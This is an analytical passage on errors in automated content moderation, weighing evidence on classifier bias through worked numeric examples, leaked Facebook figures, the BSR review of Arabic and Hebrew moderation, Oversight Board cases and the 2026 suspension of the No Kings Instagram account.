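Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz tested whether deleting toxic tweets removes more than toxic language. They had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, politely rewrite the tweets that scored above 0.5 for toxicity, which lowered the average score of these tweets from 0.71 to 0.26. Rewriting the tweets changed the distribution of embeddings, which represent the tweets' content as numbers, less than deleting them did, so the deletions must have removed something besides the language. The difference was larger at lower toxicity thresholds, where tweets were more likely to contain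 an argument as well as an insult. In another test, the researchers removed the part of the embeddings associated with toxicity. Deleting the toxic tweets still changed the distribution substantially, though somewhat less than before.

But some of the rewritten tweets lost their message too. In one, a list of crimes attributed to the Prophet Muhammad became a remark that people have described him in various ways, "including controversial ones". Because the rewrite keeps the subject, it may still be close to the original in the cloud even though it drops the accusation. That would make rewriting look better at preserving opinions than it is.

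Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz's most important point for diagnosing classifiers is that the trade-off would remain even if everyone agreed on what hate speech was and a classifier could identify it perfectly. This point doesn't depend on the distance measure. Suppose that 8% of tweets about policing break the rules, compared with 1% of tweets about farm subsidies. A perfect classifier would remove exactly those tweets, so the debate about policing would shrink more. That change is a real drawback, but it isn't evidence that the classifier learned the wrong thing.

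### When one political camp loses more posts

The same reasoning applies to political parties. *Differences in Misinformation Sharing Can Lead to Politically Asymmetric Sanctions* (Mosleh et al., 2024) studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users around the 2020 American election. Accounts that had shared a pro-Trump hashtag were about 4.4 times as likely to be suspended later as those that had shared a pro-Biden one. But the pro-Trump users had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites.

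The difference persisted when politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the news sites, and even when all the raters were Republicans, which suggests that it wasn't just a result of raters being biased against conservatives. Twitter could therefore have applied a politically neutral rule against sharing low-rated sites and still suspended more Trump supporters. This doesn't show that Twitter's rules were neutral, or that it enforced them evenly.

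Removal totals can't show whether a classifier is biased, as an invented example illustrates. Two political camps each publish 100,000 posts, of which 4,000 break the rules in Camp A and 1,000 in Camp B. An even-handed classifier catches 80% of the violations in both camps and wrongly removes 0.5% of the permitted posts. A biased classifier has the same rates for Camp B, but it catches only half of Camp A's violations and wrongly removes 1.75% of its permitted posts. Both classifiers remove 3,680 posts from Camp A and 1,295 from Camp B.

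| | Camp A, even-handed classifier | Camp A, biased classifier | Camp B, either classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating posts removed | 3,200 | 2,000 | 800 |
| Permitted posts removed | 480 | 1,680 | 495 |
| All posts removed | 3,680 | 3,680 | 1,295 |

Someone who sees only the bottom row can't distinguish the two classifiers. In both cases, Camp A's supporters would complain about the gap, and the company would answer that Camp A breaks the rules more often. Under the biased classifier, that answer would be true but wouldn't excuse removing permitted posts from Camp A at three and a half times the rate for Camp B. Equal removal rates wouldn't prove fairness either. If the platform removed 1,295 posts from each camp, it would probably be treating Camp A more leniently.

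To test for bias, an auditor has to compare how the system treats permitted posts from each political side, and do the same for violating posts. One way is to publish matching content, as Matias and colleagues did with ads during the 2018 American midterm elections. They found no evidence of political bias in Facebook's mistakes, but they had only ten mistakes to examine and could have missed a small or moderate bias.

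Comparing classifier errors also can't reveal bias in the choice of rules. A company could write a rule against behavior that is more common in one party, then enforce it with perfect consistency. The difference in enforcement between the parties would reflect what the company wanted, so the classifier would have no specification gap.

A fault that has nothing to do with politics can also affect mainly one side of a conflict. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a study of Arabic posts that Facebook deleted during the Palestine-Israel conflict, describes complaints that the deleted posts mostly supported the Palestinian side. If a classifier is worse at Arabic than at other languages, it will wrongly remove more pro-Palestinian posts even if it has learned nothing about the conflict. Users lose their posts either way, but to fix the fault, engineers would need to know whether the classifier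 is reacting to the language or the opinion.

### The 77% figure

The figure people cite most often for Arabic comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed in 2021. WIRED's *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close* reports that one of them, a December 2020 document about moderation in the Middle East and North Africa, states that algorithms for detecting terrorist content in Arabic wrongly flagged posts 77% of the time. A Facebook spokesperson told WIRED that the figure was wrong and that the company had seen no evidence of such poor performance.

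Later sources describe the figure differently. Lien and Vishwanath, in *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, write that the algorithms misclassified content 77% of the time. EFF's *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026) states that they "incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77 percent of the time".

Taken literally, these claims are very different. EFF's wording would mean that Facebook deleted about three in four non-violent Arabic posts, which can't be right for a service where Arabic was the third most common language. The most plausible reading is that 77% of the posts flagged as terrorist content were not terrorist content. That is a serious failure, but WIRED's comparison with a coin flip is misleading, because terrorist posts are so rare that flagging posts by coin toss would be wrong almost every time.

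WIRED does not report how many posts Facebook examined, who judged them or what threshold the system used. The 77% figure is best described as an internal estimate that the company disputes. It describes a system from 2020, so EFF's wider claim that excessive moderation of Arabic continues needs newer evidence.

The other leaked material gives more evidence about the cause. Most reviewers of Arabic posts worked in Casablanca, and one document described errors on posts from outside North Africa as "virtually guaranteed". Facebook also barely had enough labelled content to train its Arabic classifier. When it re-examined a set of posts by one Egyptian broadcaster, it found that reviewers had wrongly acted on 90% of them. A classifier trained on decisions like these would probably learn the same mistakes.

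### Companies' figures and outsiders' figures

Facebook's published figures looked much better. The Middle East Institute cites a Facebook report that its tools detected 94.5% of hate speech before any user reported it. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* quotes a disclosure by Haugen to the American financial regulator that internal records showed Facebook removed as little as 3–5% of hate speech.

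Both figures can be correct because they have different denominators. Suppose users publish 100,000 hateful posts and Facebook removes 4,000 of them, including 3,780 that its software found before any user reported them. Facebook can then report a proactive rate of 94.5% (3,780 of 4,000), although its recall is only 4% (4,000 of 100,000). The proactive rate doesn't measure accuracy either, because it would be just as high if half the removed posts had been harmless.

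Companies can also count the decisions they later reverse, but a low reversal rate is weak evidence of accuracy. In the political-ads audit, Facebook reversed only about 1.2% of its detections, while Le Pochat and colleagues judged that 55% of a sample of US detections were wrong. Some of this gap may come from disagreement about the definition of a political ad. But an advertiser may not bother to appeal over a cheap ad, and Facebook may wrongly reject an appeal.

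In March 2026, Meta began moving moderation on Facebook and Instagram to more advanced AI models while making deep staff cuts. A spokesperson said that in Meta's tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and caught 10% more violations.

If human reviewers made 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, the new systems would make 87. That would be a worthwhile improvement, but if automation doubled the number of decisions, the total would rise to 174 mistakes. An average can also hide poor results for a small category, such as political satire in a language with few users. An improvement over human reviewers means less where those reviewers were often wrong, as Facebook's Arabic reviewers apparently were.

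Meta employees told The Guardian that layoffs had cut some groups by half or two-thirds, leaving "skeleton teams." They said the automated tools struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and quickly removed legitimate content while leaving people few ways to appeal. Some suggested that opaque AI systems could obscure contentious decisions. Meta denied political bias and said that users can appeal.

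The employees and Meta could both be right, since a system can improve on average while getting worse at the political cases these employees see. But the employees' accounts don't provide an error rate, and people whose colleagues have just lost their jobs to a machine have reason to notice its failures, just as Meta has reason to emphasise its successes. Meta could resolve much of the dispute by publishing its error rates by language and subject and explaining who decided what counted as a mistake.

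Outside monitors have counted more restrictions, but their figures are also hard to interpret. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about a sixfold increase in the monthly rate. Meta may have become much more aggressive, or more people may have learned to report takedowns to the group. The count also doesn't show how many takedowns were mistakes, or whether a model or a person made them.

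### Inputs, thresholds and correct answers

Outside auditors rarely know what information a moderator or classifier received. Lien and Vishwanath report that Facebook used Google Translate on borderline posts for English-speaking reviewers. In one of their examples, a Mandarin insult meaning roughly "go die" reached the reviewer as "Monkey". An auditor who read the original would conclude that the reviewer had missed a hostile remark, but the translation contained no sign of one. If Facebook used the reviewer's decision as a training label for the Mandarin post, a classifier could learn that the insult was acceptable.

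Auditors also don't usually see the score or the threshold. Le Pochat and colleagues knew that Facebook had flagged a pie recipe, but not whether it had scored 0.51 or 0.99. A low threshold would be a likely cause of the errors if many harmless ads had scored just above it, while scores of 0.99 would have given Facebook more reason to look for a misleading feature. The researchers in the tweet-removal study had every score and chose their own thresholds, but they had no platform decisions to compare with them.

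Auditors with access to scores and inputs would still have to decide which answers are correct. The three researchers who read the ads knew Facebook's definition and discussed their differences, but still couldn't agree on 23% of the detected ads. Auditors can at least show how much their result depends on the disputed items. The precision of Facebook's ad detection, for example, ranges from 22% to 45% depending on how those ads are counted. The missed ads were easier to judge because the rule depended on who had placed the ad, which researchers could check against a list. They have no comparable list for checking whether someone who posts "death to the dictator" means it as a threat.

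## Case reports from platforms

Unlike most outside auditors, someone investigating a single episode can sometimes ask the company what went wrong. In several well-known cases, a person, a list or a written rule caused what looked from outside like a badly trained classifier's error.

### Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem led to riots, rocket attacks on Israel and Israeli airstrikes on Gaza. Civil society groups wrote to Meta about restrictions on Palestinian speech and a rise in antisemitic posts. The Oversight Board later recommended an independent review of whether Meta had moderated Arabic and Hebrew posts without bias. Meta commissioned the review from BSR, a sustainable business consultancy, which published its findings in September 2022.

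BSR interviewed Meta's staff and affected users, read individual cases and analysed internal data on posts in both languages. The published review contains hardly any figures, because BSR judged that the data did not meet the standard for detailed disclosure. Nobody had measured how much content in Israel and Palestine broke Meta's rules, so although BSR could identify mistakes, it could not say how many posts should have been removed in each language.

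It found that Meta over-enforced and under-enforced its rules in both Arabic and Hebrew. Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content per user and missed more violations in Hebrew. But it also removed permitted posts by Israelis and failed to remove some praise of Hamas and incitement against Israelis.

One well-established part of the explanation is that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. This could produce the pattern even if the Arabic classifier had learned exactly the right rule. Suppose users publish 10,000 permitted posts in each language, and the Arabic classifier wrongly flags 1% of the Arabic posts, or 100. Without a Hebrew classifier, Meta flags no permitted Hebrew posts automatically, but it also misses every Hebrew violation that nobody reports. The earlier table of gaps assumes that a classifier exists, so this imbalance doesn't fit any of its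 five places.

The written policy contributed too. Meta's rules on dangerous organisations incorporate US legal obligations on designated terrorist groups, including Hamas, which governed Gaza. BSR found that the policy made no exception for praising such a group's work as a government. Someone in Gaza who thanked a Hamas-run ministry for repairing a road could break the rule, while an Israeli who thanked an Israeli ministry would not. A classifier that flagged the Gazan post would be applying the policy correctly. If Meta wanted people to be able to discuss their local government, its written policy did not match its intent.

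BSR was less certain about how well the Arabic classifiers handled Palestinian Arabic. It lists their weakness on the dialect as a possible cause for Meta to investigate in one passage and calls it likely in another. One reason it gives is that the dialect is less common than others. If the training data contained little of it, that would be a gap between the labelled sample and live content. The other is that the human reviewers who produced the labels lacked the necessary linguistic and cultural knowledge, so the classifiers probably reproduced their errors. That would be a gap between policy and labels.

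BSR gives no error rates by dialect, so both explanations remain informed guesses.

Many users also complained that fewer people were seeing their posts. BSR found several possible causes other than software that recognised the subject and suppressed it. Meta had deliberately reduced the visibility of all repeatedly reshared content, regardless of topic. Two faults on Instagram had affected stories worldwide on 5 and 6 May. Wrongful removals also left "strikes" on people's accounts, which stayed in place if they did not appeal. These strikes could limit the reach of their later posts, even if no classifier flagged any of them.

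### The Al-Aqsa hashtag

During the same crisis, Meta hid the hashtag #AlAqsa from search results. People had used it extensively to refer to the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, one of the holiest sites in Islam. Israeli police had entered the mosque during prayers on 7 May.

BSR reports that an employee in Meta's outsourced services added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags while taking terms from an updated US Treasury list, which included the Al Aqsa Brigade. A classifier could have produced the same result by learning to associate the name with an armed group.

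A substitution test would not have shown whether the block list or a biased classifier was the cause. Replacing the hashtag with another mosque's name would have made the posts searchable again, just as it might have lowered a biased classifier's score. The closest match in the table is the gap between policy and labels, because a person misapplied a policy against terrorist groups. But the mistake took effect through the block list, so retraining a classifier would not have corrected it.

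### What Meta changed

In its reply, Meta (2022) committed to implementing 10 of BSR's 21 recommendations in full and four in part. It was still assessing six and declined the remaining one, which was to fund public research on how counterterrorism law should apply to social media. Meta added that the reply did not amount to accepting BSR's findings.

Meta addressed the known cause of the hashtag error by requiring outsourced staff to get internal experts' approval for proposed keywords. It also launched a Hebrew classifier, which should catch more violations but will also wrongly flag some content. Meta warned that accurate classifiers are harder to maintain in less widely spoken languages because training them requires a large amount of text.

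BSR had recommended that Meta consider a classifier for specific Arabic dialects. Meta said it had begun to experiment with one, but the classifier it described identifies a post's dialect to help send the post to a suitable reviewer. This could improve reviewers' decisions and, in time, the labels, but it would not directly change the score that the hostile-speech classifier gives a Palestinian post.

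Meta also began reviewing its definitions of praise and support for dangerous organisations, which could close the policy gap over Hamas as a government. Meta's reply includes no error rates from before or after any of these changes, so outsiders could not use it to judge whether the changes worked.

### A police cartoon in a matching bank

In September 2020, during protests in Colombia over a police killing, a Facebook user posted a cartoon based on the crest of the national police. It showed three officers beating a person on the ground, with a motto that Meta translated as "Baton and Kick". Meta removed the cartoon 16 months later because it matched an image in a bank of content about criminal organisations. According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a human reviewer had added the image to the bank by mistake.

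Meta also removed identical copies. People appealed 215 of these removals, and 210 of the appeals succeeded. Most appeal figures combine many different posts, but here reviewers in effect judged the same picture 215 times and found it permissible in 98% of cases, which is unusually strong evidence that the original decision was wrong.

Meta rejected the appeal by the user whose case reached the Board. It kept the post down under its policy on incitement instead of its policy on dangerous organisations, and later admitted that both decisions were mistaken.

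The 98% does not show how many copies Meta removed, because most people may not have appealed. Meta checked the total but barred the Board from publishing it, arguing that the number did not accurately reflect the quality of the matching systems.

As a safeguard, Meta requires two reviewers to agree before an image is added to a bank of this kind. If each had the same chance of misjudging the cartoon as the reviewers on appeal (5 errors in 215), and their errors were independent, the chance of both being wrong would have been about 1 in 1,850. That could happen occasionally in a large bank, but the reviewers may also have shared a misunderstanding.

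Another safeguard, an alert triggered by successful appeals, notified Meta's engineers of the problem around the time of this removal. But the cartoon was still in the bank when the Board raised the case a month later.

The original mistake was a mismatch between the policy and the labels, which the bank copied without any learning. A better classifier would have helped only if Meta had used it to check the bank. Meta's response to the decision, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, describes early tests of a "hygiene sweep" that uses appeals to find patterns behind wrongful removals.

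### A classifier that missed the context

The Oversight Board's 2024 paper on automation describes one of the Board's earliest cases, in which it was certain that a classifier had caused a mistaken removal. An Instagram user had posted a pink picture with Portuguese text for a breast cancer campaign popular in Brazil. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered nipples. The classifier was trained to detect nudity, but Meta allows nipples for medical purposes, and the words "Breast Cancer" appeared at the top of the picture.

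The classifier correctly detected nipples in the picture, which Meta generally forbids showing, but it did not apply the exception for breast cancer awareness. Meta then improved Instagram's detection of signs that a post is about breast cancer, including text within images. As a result, 2,500 posts that would have been removed automatically went to human reviewers over 30 days in early 2023.

This is the closest any of the Board's cases comes to an experimental repair. It suggests that the errors occurred partly because the original classifier did not use the text, although the Board does not report how many of the 2,500 posts the reviewers allowed. If the classifier received the text but ignored it, the gap was between the labels and the rule it learned. If Meta never gave it the text, more training examples could not have taught it to read the heading. A similar question would arise if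 a political post showed a terrorist group's flag under a caption condemning the group.

A system that lacks context can also leave up a violating post. The Board's paper describes a Polish post showing a striped curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with text about curtains that "hang themselves". Meta left it up, and the Board found that the company's automated systems had missed a coded call for suicide.

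The threat depends on connecting the colours with the words. Software that analysed them separately would find a curtain and a strange sentence, which might explain why Meta's systems missed the threat. The Board blamed Meta's enforcement of its policy rather than the policy itself, but that leaves open whether the systems lacked similar training examples or were unable to make the connection.

### Two videos from the war in Gaza

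In November 2023, an Instagram user posted a video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. The caption condemned the attack and tagged human rights and news organisations. Meta's systems removed the video and rejected the user's appeal, both automatically. The facts in the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* are consistent with at least three causes of the removal.

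Meta lowered its removal thresholds after the Hamas attack of 7 October and had not restored them by 11 December. The Forward's *Meta inappropriately removed content related to Israel-Hamas war, oversight board concludes* says Meta removed the video because of the lower thresholds. When the Oversight Board announced its decision, it said only that they "may have" made the problem worse.

The Board's caution seems right. Meta rejected the appeal because its classifiers indicated "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules. A video with a high enough score would have been removed under the old threshold too. Without the score and both thresholds, nobody can tell whether the threshold change caused the removal.

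Meta's policy banned videos that showed internal organs outside a medical setting. When Meta reviewed the case again, it could not tell whether this video showed any. It added that even if organs were visible, the video should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the user was raising awareness. The introduction to the policy supports that view, but the detailed rule did not let reviewers apply a warning screen to such a video. A system could therefore follow the detailed rule perfectly and still remove posts that Meta wanted to keep. The Board had already criticised a similar gap between intent and policy in a case about Sudan.

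It is odd that the classifier was highly confident about something Meta's own staff could not determine from the same video. It may have been responding to blood or a severe head injury, both of which often accompany visible organs. That would be a shortcut, and the gap would lie between the labels and the learned rule. But the score may have covered graphic violence in general rather than this one prohibition, which would make the high confidence easier to understand.

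The other video, on Facebook, appeared to show a Hamas attacker kidnapping a woman on 7 October. The Forward blames the lower thresholds for this removal too, but Quartz also mentions a Meta policy of taking down videos in which hostages were identifiable. If that policy caused the removal, the threshold may have had nothing to do with it. Meta restored both videos with warning screens, but the reversals don't show which part of the system had failed.

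### When the written rule reaches political speech

People as well as classifiers can misjudge the Persian phrase "marg bar Khamenei". It literally calls for the death of Iran's leader, and Meta forbids threats of death, so anyone who relies on a literal translation may conclude that it breaks the rule. The Oversight Board read it as "down with Khamenei".

If Meta's rule prohibited such slogans, the policy did not match what its designers intended. If the rule already allowed them as casual or non-serious uses of violent language, whoever removed them had misapplied it. In either case, a classifier could have learned to flag the phrase by reproducing the decisions in its training data.

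Mr Branding (2025), a blog that relays the Board's figures, reports that Instagram posts containing the phrase rose by 29% after the Board's decision, measured across the same pages, groups and accounts. The increase suggests that the decision had an effect, but it isn't a reliable estimate of earlier mistakes. If the whole increase came from Meta no longer removing these posts, Meta must previously have removed about 22% of them (1 − 1 ÷ 1.29). But events in Iran could also have given people more reason to use the slogan, and some may have used it more freely once they knew that Meta allowed it.

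In a Russian case from the Board's 2024 paper, a supporter of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny called another user a "cowardly bot". Meta removed the comment because its bullying policy treated "cowardly" as a negative claim about someone's character. The Board accepted that this may have been a correct strict reading of the policy, but objected that it restricted political argument too much. The case shows a specification gap only if Meta had not wanted the rule to cover such exchanges, which the Board's objection does not establish.

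A person or a model that removed the Ecuadorian greeting "my cholo" could likewise have been following Meta's clause on unclear intentions.

Meta's 2026 rule on "antifa" could also apply to ordinary political argument. According to The Intercept, Meta may penalise a post that combines the word with "military language" or a reference to historical violence, including wars. Someone who compared today's movement with the fight against fascism in the Second World War could have the post removed.

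### The No Kings account

On 17 October 2026, the No Kings Coalition, which organises protests against President Trump, held nearly 3,000 events across the United States to encourage early voting in the midterm elections. At about 1:30 pm Eastern time, Meta suspended the coalition's Instagram account. In an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, the No Kings Coalition (2026) wrote that the account became visible again at 3:03 pm, but that its administrators could not use it until 5:41 pm.

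Meta changed its explanation within a day. Its spokesman Andy Stone first said that accounts can trigger automated systems when they "post, share or comment at very high frequencies", as quoted in TheWrap's *No Kings Instagram Account Disappears Amid Nationwide Trump Protests*. The coalition replied that it had posted only a few times in the previous 24 hours, apart from livestreaming to thousands of people.

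Stone then said that the spike had mainly been in reading, not posting. The New Republic's *Meta Defends Blocking No Kings’ Instagram in the Middle of Event* reports him saying that Meta's network security systems had detected a tool based on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reading profiles, posts and hashtags in bursts at about four times the earlier volume. The coalition continued to dispute Meta's account, but UA.News' *No Kings says Meta will not change policy*, citing Ars Technica, says that the coalition's social media team had used Claude to search for keywords and hashtags. This supports part of Stone's later explanation, though not the claim about volume.

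If Stone's first explanation had been right, Meta's systems would have mistaken political mobilisation for abuse, since a busy protest and a spam network can both produce a surge of posts. Under the later explanation, the protest mattered only indirectly. It may have led the team to follow more online discussion than usual, but the system reacted to how fast a tool was reading other people's pages and need not have analysed anything the coalition had written.

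The system may have classified the traffic correctly. Stone said the requests resembled a bot's, and they did come from an automated tool. In that case, the mistake would have been taking down a well-known organisation's public page in response, which is a gap between score and action. If Meta's rules called for suspension when traffic was classified this way, the gap was instead between intent and policy. UA.News reports that, according to the coalition, Meta told the group on 30 October that it had no plans to change the policy the coalition blames for excessive automated restrictions.

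It is unclear whether a learned model was involved. "Network security systems" could include a model trained on the behaviour of known bots, but could equally mean a fixed limit, such as suspending any account whose requests quadruple within an hour. A fixed limit has no training data, so it cannot learn a misleading feature. If Meta did use a trained model, changing habits are a plausible cause. A model trained when almost all automated reading came from spammers would do badly once campaign staff began using AI tools for ordinary research. The coalition has asked Meta to release its enforcement logs, which might show which kind of system it used.

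Some of Meta's critics suspected political motives. UA.News says that Ars Technica found no evidence that the Trump administration had requested the suspension or that Meta's employees had acted for political reasons. Dagens PS's *Meta pressas efter avstängt konto inför valet*, a Swedish report that also draws on Ars Technica, adds that Meta disclosed a similar mistaken shutdown of a Republican account on Facebook. One account from each side is not enough to show that the system is even-handed.

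Stone's explanation also doesn't account for the coalition's report that #NoKings stopped showing content on Instagram's desktop site for part of that afternoon. A limit on how fast one account can read would not obviously do that to a hashtag that many other people were using. If the report is accurate, the cause may have been another fault or a block list entry like the one that hid #AlAqsa.

The National reports that the Oversight Board believed the account should have been in Meta's cross-check programme, which gives selected accounts extra review before Meta acts against them. The Board thought this would probably have prevented the suspension. But cross-check helps only accounts that Meta already considers important. A small local group that used the same tool would still be at risk, because cross-check would not change the system that made the mistake.

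### Which errors become cases

Sorted by cause, the cases contain little direct evidence of shortcut features:

| Case | What the evidence establishes | What remains uncertain | Place in the table of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic and Hebrew posts | Meta had a hostile-speech classifier only for Arabic | Whether the Arabic classifiers did worse on Palestinian posts, and why | None for the missing classifier; perhaps policy to labels, or labelled sample to live content |
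| #AlAqsa | An employee added it to a block list | Little | Closest to policy to labels |
| Police cartoon | A reviewer's mistake entered a matching bank | Why the check by two reviewers failed | Policy to labels |
| Breast cancer picture | A nudity classifier ignored a written exception | Whether the classifier received the text | Labels to learned rule, or a missing input |
| Al-Shifa video | Software decided both the removal and the appeal | Whether the lower threshold mattered, and what raised the score | Intent to policy, labels to learned rule, score to action, or a combination |
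| Hostage video | Meta reversed the removal | Whether the hostage policy or the threshold caused it | Intent to policy or score to action |
| "Marg bar Khamenei" | The literal and idiomatic readings conflict | Whether the rule covered the slogan | Intent to policy or policy to labels |
| No Kings account | An automated system suspended it, according to Meta | Whether that system used a learned model | Score to action or intent to policy |

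Cases with a clearly identified cause will tend to involve human mistakes, even if learned errors such as shortcuts are more common, because human mistakes are easier to trace. If a person adds the wrong term to a list, investigators can find the entry. A neural network has no such entry for a misleading feature. To learn what raised the hospital video's score, someone would have to alter the video, perhaps by blurring the blood, and run it through the classifier again.

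Case reports also over-represent errors that people notice. Users learn that a post has disappeared and can appeal, but BSR found that Meta did not notify them when it reduced a post's visibility. A user whose threat stays up has no reason to complain, and its target may never see it. Meta told BSR that it had no specific metrics for under-enforcement.

The Oversight Board then chooses from the appeals it receives. It took the two Gaza videos because freedom of expression was under pressure in the war and because it considered them representative of appeals from the region, though they may not be representative of moderation errors there. Suspended accounts were even less likely to reach the Board, which did not plan to pilot reviews of account-level decisions until 2026, according to Mr Branding. The public has mostly heard about suspensions from the press, which pays more attention to a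 national protest movement than to a parish council.

Journalists' lists have a similar limitation, because they cannot show on their own whether moderation is biased. Popular Information's *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* places the suspension in a series of "errors" affecting Trump's critics, including Brazil's President Lula and Albanian groups protesting against a resort planned by Trump's son-in-law. Suppose that Meta wrongly restricted 1,000 political accounts in a month, 500 on each side. A reporter who followed one side could compile a long, accurate list without any bias in the system, and a biased system could produce the same list.

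The same article mentions "ICE Sighting-Chicagoland", a Facebook page that Meta took down at the request of the US Department of Justice. The removal was deliberate, so it does not count as a classifier error, whether or not it was justified.

Still, a single case can disprove a claim that a safeguard works. The Colombian cartoon case showed that an image could stay in a matching bank after 210 successful appeals and an alert to engineers, but not how many other images were in the same position. Meta fully answered 24 of the Board's 26 questions in that case, and one of its two partial answers concerned the accuracy and error rates of the matching banks. Meta was not measuring accuracy separately for each content policy at the time, so it may not have known how often its banks made this kind of mistake.
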